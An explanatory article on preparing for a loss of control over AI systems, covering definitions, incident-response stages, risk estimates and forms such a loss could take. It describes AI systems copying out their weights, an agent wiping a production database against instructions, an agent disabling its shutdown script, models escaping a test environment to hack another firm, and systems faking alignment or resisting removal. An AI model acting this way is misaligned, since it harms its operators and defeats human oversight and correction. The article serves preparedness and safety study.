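# Planning for a Catastrophic Failure of AI Alignment: Containment, Shutdown and Emergency Response

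## What it means to lose control of an AI system

Planning for a catastrophic failure of AI alignment means deciding in advance what developers, governments and the public would do if an advanced AI system began to act outside human control. Such a plan covers how people would notice the failure, stop the system from spreading, remove it and repair the damage, including damage caused by the response itself. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, traces the worry about losing control to the computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, dates the most directly relevant work on planning to only the past year or so, and notes that researchers have not yet agreed on what "loss of control" covers.

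### Why anyone with the file can run the model

Engineers build a modern AI model by training a network of simple processing units on a vast body of text, images or other data, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. Whenever the model makes a mistake, the training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections between units. These strengths are numbers called weights. A finished model is essentially a file of weights, plus a fairly small amount of code that tells a computer how to use them.

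Producing the file is the expensive part. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The first stage of training alone uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. These chips sit in data centres, large buildings that supply electricity, cooling and fast network connections.

Copying a model's weights is an ordinary data transfer, and running one copy takes far less computing power than training the model did. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download and cannot recall the copies afterward. Others keep the weights on guarded servers, but a thief might steal them, or a capable enough model might send them out itself. Deleting one copy leaves the others intact. However, a model can act only while a powered physical machine is running it, and most ideas for stopping a runaway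 system depend on that.

A model alone takes in data and produces an output. Developers turn it into an agent by adding software that lets it plan, use tools such as a web browser or a command line, and take many steps towards a goal. A chatbot's bad answer does no harm until a person acts on it, whereas an agent may send a payment or delete files before anyone checks.

An AI system is aligned when its goals and behaviour match what its developers and society intend. Alignment is hard to achieve because developers do not set a model's goals directly. They reward some outputs and penalise others, and the model may learn something different from what they meant to teach. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. First, the reward may be a poor stand-in for the real aim. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that an answer was right,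 without making the answers right more often. Second, the model may learn the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

Alignment and control are separate matters. A misaligned system remains under control as long as people can correct it or switch it off. Solving alignment would not remove every danger, because a highly capable system in a sensitive position could still malfunction for reasons unrelated to its goals, as Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) argue in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*.

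### Four definitions

Other industries' uses of the term "loss of control" do little to clarify what it means for AI. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that in aviation it can mean that an aircraft departs from its intended flight path, and in the nuclear industry that a licensed radioactive source disappears. They also reviewed 130 works on the dangers of advanced AI and found that most never used the phrase, so they had to decide for themselves which scenarios counted as loss of control.

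Bengio and colleagues use the term "loss of control" for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose systems "operate outside of anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". General-purpose systems can do many kinds of task, unlike a chess program or a spam filter. The previous year's edition of their report instead said "no clear path to regaining control". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of what safety researchers should work on, still uses that phrase. The newer wording clearly includes cases in which people do regain control but doing so is extremely costly, which the older wording left in doubt.

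Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) at RAND, a US research organisation, define loss of control in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* as situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. Their definition does not depend on whether control can be regained.

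*AI Loss of Control Risk*, published in February 2026 by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, drops the requirement that the system be general-purpose. Under its definition, an operator has lost control of an AI system once the system has moved so far outside its authorised constraints that the operator is "no longer able to prevent, constrain, or revert undesired and unintended outcomes", even if those outcomes are not catastrophic.

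The EU defines loss of control in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary means for AI companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists it among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess, and describes it as the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Because of the word "reliably", this description would, read by itself, cover a model that usually follows instructions but sometimes does not. The surrounding text narrows it somewhat, since a risk counts as systemic only if it could have a significant impact on the EU market and spread at scale. That text also mentions irreversibility, but only as a feature that may contribute to a risk being systemic.

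| Definition | Which systems | How much harm | What is said of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | One or more general-purpose systems | No threshold | Extremely costly or impossible |
| Somani and colleagues | An autonomous, general-purpose AI | Potentially catastrophic | Nothing |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Any AI system | Any undesired and unintended outcome | The operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert the outcome |
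| EU Code of Practice | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Significant impact on the EU market | Not a condition |

A bill before the US Congress defines loss of control still more widely. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would include cases where a system merely operates beyond the scope its designers intended.

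Gruetzemacher adopts Bengio and colleagues' definition, arguing that it confines the subject to catastrophic and existential risks, but that seems to read too much into the definition. An agent could copy itself onto rented servers in forty countries and do very little there, and regaining control of it might still be extremely expensive. The cost of recovery and the size of the harm will often rise together, but they are different measurements, and only Somani and colleagues include potential catastrophe in their definition.

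### Misuse and ordinary failure

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which arise from wide adoption across society. Loss of control is classed as a malfunction. In malicious use, a person uses the system to do harm, so the remedy is largely to find and stop that person. When control is lost, there may be nobody to arrest or bargain with, and nobody who could call the system off.

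The boundary between misuse and loss of control is not clean, because someone might deliberately design or instruct a system to escape human control, whether from malice or from a belief that AI systems ought to be free. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats loss-of-control scenarios as ranging from accidental to intentional. An intentional escape begins as misuse and becomes a loss of control once even the person who started it can no longer stop it.

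Ordinary failures do not count as loss of control. AI systems have cited court cases that do not exist, and one agent exposed a user's private image by sending it to an outside tool. Some of these failures do real damage, but the system is not working against the people who try to correct it. According to Bengio and colleagues, the severe scenarios would require systems that have much greater capabilities and use them to undermine oversight. This describes the most feared cases well, but it works less well as a boundary, because their own definition does not mention the system's role, and a fast, widely copied, badly broken program could also be extremely hard to stop.

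### Three cases

Definitions of loss of control differ on whether they cover an agent that oversteps its task but is stopped within an hour. Stix and colleagues discuss a real example, a coding agent that wiped an entire production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. They conclude that the event fits the EU definition, since the user could not reliably direct the system, but not the definition in the 2025 edition of the international report, since regaining control was simple. It does not fit the 2026 definition either. Under the Institute for Security and Technology's definition, the result depends on how the word "or" is read. If an operator must have lost every means of preventing, constraining or reversing the outcome, the incident does not qualify, because the agent could be stopped. If losing one of them is enough, wiping a database that has no backup qualifies.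 The institute's scale of warning levels supports the first reading, because it places isolated incidents of this kind at level 2 and reserves level 5 for a fundamental compromise of control mechanisms.

But with access to a power grid, the same agent might do potentially catastrophic harm within an hour. That could meet Somani and colleagues' definition of loss of control even if people regained control soon afterwards. Temporary loss of control has also occurred in a more serious incident. CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) describes an intrusion that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which OpenAI's models left an isolated test environment and hacked into another company's systems before defenders dealt with the attack.

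If criminals steal a model's weights and run it on their own machines, the developer has lost control of the model but the criminals have gained it. The system is not outside *anyone's* control, so the case falls outside Bengio and colleagues' definition. Somani and colleagues would presumably exclude it too, because the people running the model intend the consequences. Under the Institute for Security and Technology's definition, the answer depends on whether "the human operator" is the company that trained the model or the gang that runs it. The EU Code treats theft mainly as a security matter, under a separate commitment to protect models from unauthorised access and release, but its glossary uses a single term, "(self-)exfiltration", for the removal of weights by an outsider or by the model itself. A single term is practical because in the first hours the developer may know only that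 the weights have gone, and will want to find the machines that hold them whoever took them. The theft can also become a loss of control later, if the thieves strip out the safeguards, set the model running as an agent and find that it no longer obeys them.

The hardest case to classify is an economy that can no longer do without its AI systems. No system has broken a rule, and each has an owner who could switch it off, but switching them all off would stop hospitals, payments and food deliveries, so nobody does. Bengio and colleagues distinguish *active* loss of control from a *passive* kind, in which over-reliance on AI erodes human control, and their chapter on loss of control leaves the passive kind aside. Gruetzemacher starts from the same definition but includes the passive kind, as a form of accidental loss of control in which people lose the skills to manage without the systems or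 become unable to agree to shut them off. Both positions are defensible. Regaining control would be extremely costly in such an economy, but whether control has been lost depends on whether a switch still counts as control when using it would do too much harm. The other definitions fit this case poorly because they require a particular system that has escaped its constraints or that humans cannot direct, and here every system may be following its instructions.

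A narrow definition of loss of control better describes what people should fear, but it is a poor test of when to act. Responders learn whether they can easily regain control only by trying, so an emergency plan that waited for proof of a loss in the strict sense would start too late. The plan needs a looser trigger, closer to the EU wording. However, Stix and colleagues warn that applying the phrase "loss of control" to minor failures would amount to crying wolf and would feed the suspicion that the whole danger is speculative. It is probably sensible to keep the phrase for the strict sense and let plans respond to a wider class of incidents, most of which will turn out to be less serious.

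### The stages of a response

A 2012 guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology sets out a standard sequence for handling computer security incidents: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review of what happened. Gruetzemacher adapts this sequence to AI with a few changes. He makes verification a separate step after detection and renames eradication "threat neutralisation", meaning the permanent removal of the system.

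Suppose an agent has copied its weights to servers it rented from several cloud companies. Preparation is everything people did beforehand, such as settling who may order a server offline and rehearsing the order. Detection begins when someone notices strange traffic or an unexplained bill, and verification establishes that the cause is a runaway agent and not a human hacker or a billing error. To contain the agent, the cloud companies suspend its accounts and disconnect its machines from the network so that it cannot spread or act. The agent may still exist after that, so removal means finding every copy, including dormant ones. Recovery means restoring whatever the agent or the responders disabled.

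The order of the last three steps matters. If the companies restore the network while a dormant copy of the system survives, they are back where they were before containment, and they may be worse off if the system can learn from the first attempt. The early steps involve a trade-off between speed and accuracy. Gruetzemacher argues that containment should still function when detection and verification work badly, because some incidents could unfold faster than humans can decide. But a measure that takes effect without verification will sometimes respond to a false alarm, which is tolerable only if its effects are easy to undo.

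Prevention lowers the chance that an AI system escapes control, through alignment research, testing before release and strict limits on what an agent may access. Planning for a failure means deciding how to respond if a system escapes anyway. Some measures serve both purposes, since an agent with few permissions is less likely to escape and easier to contain if it does, but many serve only one. Somani and colleagues, for example, found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and better alignment research would not supply them.

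If recovery must be extremely costly for an event to count as a loss of control, then whether an event qualifies depends partly on how people planned for it. An agent loose on servers whose owners can identify and isolate it within minutes is a short-lived problem. The same agent could meet the strictest definition on the list if there were no agreement on who may disconnect the servers and no means of finding the copies.

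## How likely catastrophic misalignment is

No AI system has yet caused a national or global catastrophe by escaping human control, so nobody can calculate the odds from past cases. Forecasts instead come from breaking the event into steps and judging how likely each one is, or from asking researchers and forecasters what they expect. The estimates range from about one in a thousand to near certainty.

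### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021), then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability that by 2070 AI systems would permanently disempower humanity by seeking power in ways nobody intended. He split this outcome into six premises and gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones were true, so the product of the six is the probability that all of them are true.

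The argument concerns what he calls APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware) systems. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. It also makes and carries out plans, and understands fairly accurately what it would achieve by gaining power over people. Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a system with a flawed goal might seek them even if it isn't hostile to people.

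Carlsmith gives 65% to the first premise, that building APS systems will become possible and affordable by 2070. Forecasts of this kind are unreliable. In the latest of the surveys of AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts has run since 2016, described in Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. They gave the same chance that every occupation could be automated by 2098. But an APS system has to beat the best humans only at some tasks, and the 2016 survey had put the date for machines doing every task at 2061. Given how far AI agents have come since 2021, 65% by 2070 now looks low, if anything.

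The second premise, to which Carlsmith assigns 80%, is that there will be strong incentives to build such systems. He thinks that many valuable tasks need planning, and that training may produce it whether or not developers want it. Most of his remaining 20% reflects the possibility that a collection of narrow tools, none of which plans or understands its situation, could do the same work. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) describes agents that compare insurance plans and negotiate contracts with suppliers. This is good evidence of demand for planning, though not yet of demand for strategic awareness.

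Carlsmith gives only 40% to the third premise, that APS systems which do not seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones which do but still look attractive enough to deploy. A safe system in this sense only needs to behave acceptably in the situations it will actually meet, under whatever monitoring and limits people impose. That does not require perfect goals, and it may be a fairly low bar. Developers could train hard against any power-seeking they observe, and tests would probably expose many failures before release. Carlsmith is also unsure how common it would be for systems to pretend to be aligned, since this is a rather specific behaviour.

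Carlsmith replies that penalising a system for lying may teach it only to avoid the lies that people detect, and that a company might deploy a doubtful system anyway, because it is profitable or because a rival is about to release one. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which maps Carlsmith's premises onto claims that researchers can check against evidence, adds the precondition that some systems must be able to tell whether they are in training or in use.

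The fourth premise, which Carlsmith puts at 65%, is that some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. He cites costs of about $160 billion for Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for Covid-19 in the United States. Carlsmith expects smaller failures to come first. These warning shots would give companies and governments strong reasons to act before the losses grew so large, but he doubts that they would be enough. A fix may correct the behaviour that people saw without changing the underlying goal. More capable systems would also be better at judging which attempts people would catch, so warnings could become rarer as the danger grew. He compares this to climate change, where emissions remain an unsolved problem although the first calculations of the greenhouse effect date from 1896.

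The fifth premise, which Carlsmith puts at 40%, is that this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. A trillion dollars of damage, about six times that of Hurricane Katrina, falls far short of ending human control. To go further, the systems would have to win computing power, money and labour from people who had noticed the problem and had AI tools of their own. This persuades Carlsmith to put the premise below even odds. He keeps it as high as 40% partly because many systems could together leave people with no say, even if no single system conquered the world. If AI development sped up sharply, there might also be little time between the first serious failure and one that people could not correct.

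Carlsmith assigns a 95% probability to the sixth premise, that such disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, which he defines loosely as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation. He doubts the optimistic view that highly intelligent systems would converge on good values and build a good world without us. If engineers program a system to lose at chess, for example, making it more intelligent will make it better at losing but will not make it try to reduce poverty.

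| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Chance that all premises so far hold | The same, with premise 5 at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 52% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 20.8% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 13.5% |
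| 5. The power-seeking disempowers humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 2.6% |

The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

Multiplying a long list of probabilities can give an answer that is too low. People find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so they may set the later probabilities too low. They also hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the answer. And the catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false, for example if someone built such systems out of curiosity. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises and again got about 5%, but he admits he had already grown used to the longer list. When he put low and high values into all six premises, the total ranged from about 1% to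 about 40%. His own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

So the 5% figure deserves little weight as a forecast. The list of premises is more useful because it shows where people disagree and where a given policy could make a difference.

### Where a contingency plan enters

Alignment research addresses the third premise, deployment rules mostly address the fourth, and a contingency plan mainly addresses the fifth. At that stage, misaligned systems are already deployed and doing great damage, and the question is whether people can correct them before the loss becomes permanent.

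If good planning cut the probability of the fifth premise from 40% to 20% and changed nothing else, the total would fall from 5.1% to 2.6% (last column of the table). Because the total is the product of the premises' probabilities, halving any one of them halves the total, so someone who starts from 10% would end at 5%. In Carlsmith's original figures, the chance of a trillion-dollar failure that stops short of disempowerment would rise from 8.1% to 10.8%, since the plan turns some permanent losses into recoverable ones.

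The 20% is only an illustration, and nobody has shown that planning could achieve it. Carlsmith's 40% already includes some hope that people would respond well. He imagines a serious failure leading to product recalls, new laws, international agreements and perhaps bans on certain automated systems. He notes that nuclear accidents reduced the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States. A plan can improve the odds only by making the response faster or better than the improvised one he assumes.

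There are also cases where a plan would barely help. A misaligned system might behave well for years after deployment because openly seeking power was not yet worth the risk, and responders cannot contain a system they have no reason to suspect. However, a plan could also help at an earlier stage, which the table does not account for. If responders stopped a runaway agent after $10 billion of damage, the fourth premise would be false and the fifth would never arise.

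### What researchers and forecasters expect

AI Impacts ran the largest recent survey of AI researchers, collecting answers in December 2024 and publishing the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio, it wrote to 19,874 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained in the analysis after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

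One question was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. The median is the better guide to a typical respondent because a few very high answers pull the mean up, but the answers varied widely. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reports that a quarter of them were at or below 1% and another quarter at or above 25%, and concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

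The same question appeared in the 2023 edition, which reached 2,778 researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for that year, from the 1,321 people who received this version of the question. The median doubled in little over a year, but the mean hardly moved. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and in the 2024 results, pooled over three versions of the question, only 51% of respondents gave 10% or more, so a slightly different sample could have brought the median back down.

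AI Impacts also asked researchers to divide 100% among possible long-run effects of machines that outperform humans at everything, from extremely good to extremely bad. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of those optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, which is far more risk than people would accept from an aircraft.

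The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament, held from June to October 2022, that compared the forecasts of experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* gives the results for AI. A catastrophe was defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median AI expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 12% and of AI-caused extinction at 3%, while the median superforecaster gave 2.1% and 0.38%.

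Neither group clearly deserves more trust. The experts know the technology better, but they may have chosen their field because AI worried them. In the tournament, 42% of the experts had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, which takes AI risk very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The superforecasters have the better forecasting record, but they earned it on questions that resolved within months or a few years, and nobody has a record of predicting unprecedented events decades ahead.

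Discussion does not seem to resolve disagreements about this risk easily. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The concerned participants, all experts in relevant fields, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptical participants, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%, a more than 160-fold difference.

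### What wording and selection do to the numbers

The gap between 2042 and 2098 in the AI Impacts survey shows how much wording can matter, since machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys.

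The effect seems smaller for the question about extinction or disempowerment. AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents different versions of this question, one of which adds a hundred-year limit. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, every version had a median of 5% or 10% in 2023. This makes it less likely that the result depends on one odd wording, though the difference between 5% and 10% is large enough to matter.

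The question's vagueness is a harder problem. The general version mentions neither misalignment nor loss of control, so a respondent could be thinking of a dictator who uses AI to enslave everyone else. It also sets no deadline and combines extinction with disempowerment, which a respondent might consider much more likely. The tournament question was about mass death by 2100, and Carlsmith's is about unintended power-seeking by 2070. The 10%, 2.1% and 5% figures are therefore not estimates of the same risk.

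Selection may bias the results in either direction. When nine in ten people do not reply, those who do may be more worried about AI, or may simply think it will be important. AI Impacts believes its sample has too few researchers from the leading companies, which now publish less in the venues it sampled from. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the audience gave a much higher mean answer, 50.5%, to an adapted version of the extinction question. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, self-selection probably explains much of the difference from the researchers, along with changes to the wording and the two years of AI progress in between.

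The same caution applies to the personal estimates that were widely reported in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (*Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, International Business Times Australia, 2026). The alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026).

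Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, has published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies, in which Geoffrey Irving puts the chance of human extinction at about 50% and Neel Nanda at 10% or more. SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and that Palisade itself says they are not representative. The interviewees know a great deal about current systems, so their worry carries some weight, but it is poor evidence of what most of their colleagues think.

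### Near certainty and near zero

The best-known argument that catastrophe is likely comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Soares says of everyone dying, "I do think that is the most likely outcome". Yudkowsky prefers not to give a percentage.

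According to International Business Times Australia's summary of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that intelligence does not stop at the human level, and that the goals developers specify in training will not be the ones that matter once a system can rewrite itself. They also argue that engineers grow neural networks rather than design them, so nobody can inspect what a network is planning. In Carlsmith's terms, they put the third, fourth and fifth premises close to 100% for any superhuman system built with present methods. Even with Carlsmith's doubts about the first two premises and the last, the probability of catastrophe by 2070 would then be about 49%.

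Critics object that there is little detail about how superhuman intelligence would lead to everyone's death. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that a scientific claim must be open to disproof. In the same report, Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also trained in microbiology, doubts a popular scenario in which an AI system kills everyone with a new virus, because making a virus depends on sequence, temperature and timing, and an error in any of them makes the whole process fail. Soares suggests that a system might work through an automated laboratory, and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project thinks it could trick a person into doing the work. Xing's point seems a good reason to doubt a quick extinction by virus, but it is a weaker objection to Carlsmith's fifth premise, under which people may lose power without dying.

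Low estimates also rest on an argument. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world roughly as electricity did, over decades, because organisations adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. In their view, intelligence is different from power, and a system would normally have to prove itself in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones. They regard catastrophic misalignment as highly speculative and would rather make society resilient to many kinds of failure. They have also argued that nobody can justify a numerical probability of such a catastrophe, because there are no similar past events to count and no tested theory to derive it from.

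Slow adoption protects people when an AI system needs permission to act. It protects them less when a system takes access without permission, as OpenAI's agents did in the July 2026 intrusion, although defenders dealt with that attack.

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people who expect a very intelligent system to want power are confusing intelligence with the urge to dominate. Animals have that urge because evolution favoured it, and AI systems did not evolve that way. Carlsmith's argument does not need such an urge, since a system could seek power purely as a means to another goal. But LeCun and Zador are right that power-seeking does not come automatically with intelligence. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that control over resources could help a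 system reach other goals, and say that whether it would seek such control depends on the system and its constraints.

In the international report, Bengio and colleagues describe experts as divided on how likely loss of control is, with some finding the scenarios implausible and others taking them very seriously. This division is likely to last, because the two sides disagree mostly about systems that do not exist yet, and evidence from current systems fits both views reasonably well.

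### Recoverable and irrecoverable disasters

Most of the numbers so far concern irreversible outcomes. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three: human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment. They argue that evidence of severe disruption does not establish any of these, because one must also explain why every attempt to intervene, survive or rebuild would fail. For the same reason, a recoverable disaster should be considerably more likely than an irreversible one.

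The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts collected between 19 May and 10 June 2026 from a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public 35%. In 2022, superforecasters had thought extinction much less likely than experts did, but they thought this lesser disaster slightly more likely.

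The institute asked the panel separately about an AI-related catastrophe that would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. If AI progress up to 2030 is slow, the median expert puts the chance at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, meaning AI matches or surpasses the best humans across mental and physical tasks, the figures are 5% and 10%. The chance of the lesser event by 2050, 62% across all scenarios, is about twelve times the 5% for this catastrophe under rapid progress.

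Other experts give high probabilities for an intermediate level of harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a late 2025 study that surveyed 272 experts over three rounds. They estimated that 18 of 24 risks each had a more than 10% chance of leading to a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business went on as usual. A catastrophic outcome meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With practical measures to reduce the risks, only five remained above 10%.

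These thresholds do not exactly separate recoverable catastrophes from irrecoverable ones. Humanity could recover from the death of one person in ten, terrible as that would be, and it could lose control permanently without any mass death. The lower thresholds are also quite low. Hurricane Katrina would have passed the $100 billion mark, by the estimate Carlsmith cites.

Not every event above those thresholds would call for a plan against rogue AI, either. The panel in the 2026 survey most often expected the harm to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks. An operator can correct a faulty program in a power grid by ordinary means, and a human gang may be behind a cyberattack. The 62% therefore overstates how often people would need to contain a system that nobody controls, and no survey has collected estimates of that number directly. The closest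 estimate comes from Carlsmith's first four premises, which together give a 13.5% chance that misaligned systems will cause more than $1 trillion of damage by 2070. In his figures, people keep or regain control in 60% of those cases.

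## The forms that a loss of control could take

Humans could be left unable to regain control if an AI agent escaped from a data centre overnight, or if people slowly became unnecessary to the economy, but a response suited to the first case would be useless in the second. Stix and colleagues grade cases by the harm they cause, while Gruetzemacher sorts them by the response they require.

### Degrees of harm

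Stix and colleagues found 40 published scenarios that fit at least one of four definitions of loss of control, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to assess. They plotted each by severity (how many people it harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt), and used the results to define three degrees of loss of control.

A *deviation* does limited damage and is easy to stop. For example, a user asked OpenAI's agent Operator only to find the cheapest option, and it bought the goods without asking. Stix and colleagues set the upper limit for damage at about $1.4 billion, based on a threshold that the US Department of Homeland Security used in 2011 for cyberattacks of national importance, adjusted for inflation. They do not count anything below this limit as loss of control.

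*Bounded* loss of control does great harm and is hard but possible to contain. In one such scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and resists removal while hospitals and ports slow drastically. *Strict* loss of control is total and permanent, as in human extinction. Of the 12 scenarios, eight were bounded and four were strict.

Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both axes, so the graph cannot show severity and persistence varying independently, as they might in practice. It has no proper place for a population of agents that does little harm but that nobody can eradicate, or for a catastrophe that people stop within an hour. The bounded category runs from $1.4 billion to just short of extinction, which is too wide a range to guide a response. The method also leaves out human disempowerment, because its effects are too uncertain to price.

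### Gruetzemacher's eight cells

Gruetzemacher separates cases in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. Only the recoverable cases need a response plan, since in the others any useful work has to happen beforehand. He divides the recoverable cases into adversarial ones, where a system deliberately undermines human control, and accidental ones, where the trouble comes from how systems interact or how much people depend on them. He recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidental cases, because breaking the links that sustain the process should stop it, and an escalating series of measures for adversarial cases, because the system adapts to whatever responders do.

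Gruetzemacher classifies adversarial cases by the system's strategic capability and its entrenchment, meaning how deeply it has embedded itself in infrastructure. When both are low, he calls the system a "nuisance rogue". This might be a coding agent that disables the script meant to end its session, but runs on one server that an administrator can unplug. High capability with little entrenchment gives the "self-exfiltration window", in which a leading model could, for example, have just copied its weights to a rented cluster and have no backup yet. Low capability with deep entrenchment gives a swarm, such as thousands of copies of a mediocre model on hacked office servers. In the worst case, both are high. An example would be a system that has routed a country's freight for years, controls money through front companies and has prepared for attempts to remove it. Gruetzemacher uses "rogue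 AI" only for this last case, which is much narrower than the common use of the term.

For accidental cases, he replaces capability with the speed of events and how tightly systems are coupled. Slow events with little entrenchment are "sub-LOC", as when a hospital's scheduling software starts ignoring corrections and staff are back to a paper rota by the afternoon. Fast events with little entrenchment are cascades, such as pricing agents at rival firms driving each other's prices to absurd levels. Slow events with deep entrenchment are "slow capture", as in a tax authority that has trained no human assessors for fifteen years. When events are fast and entrenchment is deep, he expects "emergent autonomous dynamics". For example, agents that buy electricity, balance the grid and run data centres might fall into a pattern that no system planned, which deprives other users of power and returns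 whenever operators intervene.

Two of the eight cells, the nuisance rogue and sub-LOC, do not meet the definition of loss of control that Gruetzemacher adopts, since regaining control is fairly easy in both. They are still worth including because an incident can move from one cell to another. For example, the self-exfiltration window is temporary by definition, and a capable system that uses it well ends up entrenched.

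During an incident, responders may also find it hard to tell an adversary from an accident. Emergent dynamics can look like deliberate resistance, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he does not explain how responders would tell the two apart. If they mistake an adversary for an accident and quickly reset everything, they give the adversary a second attempt.

Four of these forms need a closer look because they differ so much in how much time people would have to respond. The times in the table are rough judgements, and only the time for cascades is based on real events.

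| Shape | Time to respond | What it needs to keep going | What could work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system that has just escaped | Hours to days | A few machines with suitable chips, and a network connection | Finding and isolating those machines |
| A population of self-copying agents | Weeks to months, while it grows | Many hacked or rented computers, and security holes | Removing copies faster than they multiply |
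| A fast cascade | Minutes or less | Rapid links between systems that may act without approval | Delays and halts that work automatically |
| Gradual disempowerment | Years, perhaps decades | Dependence on AI, and competition that punishes holding back | Keeping human skills, rights and alternatives in use |

### A system that has just escaped

At this stage the system still needs a physical place to run. A leading model needs many specialised chips, and relatively few sites have enough of them, so investigators who act quickly have a short list to search.

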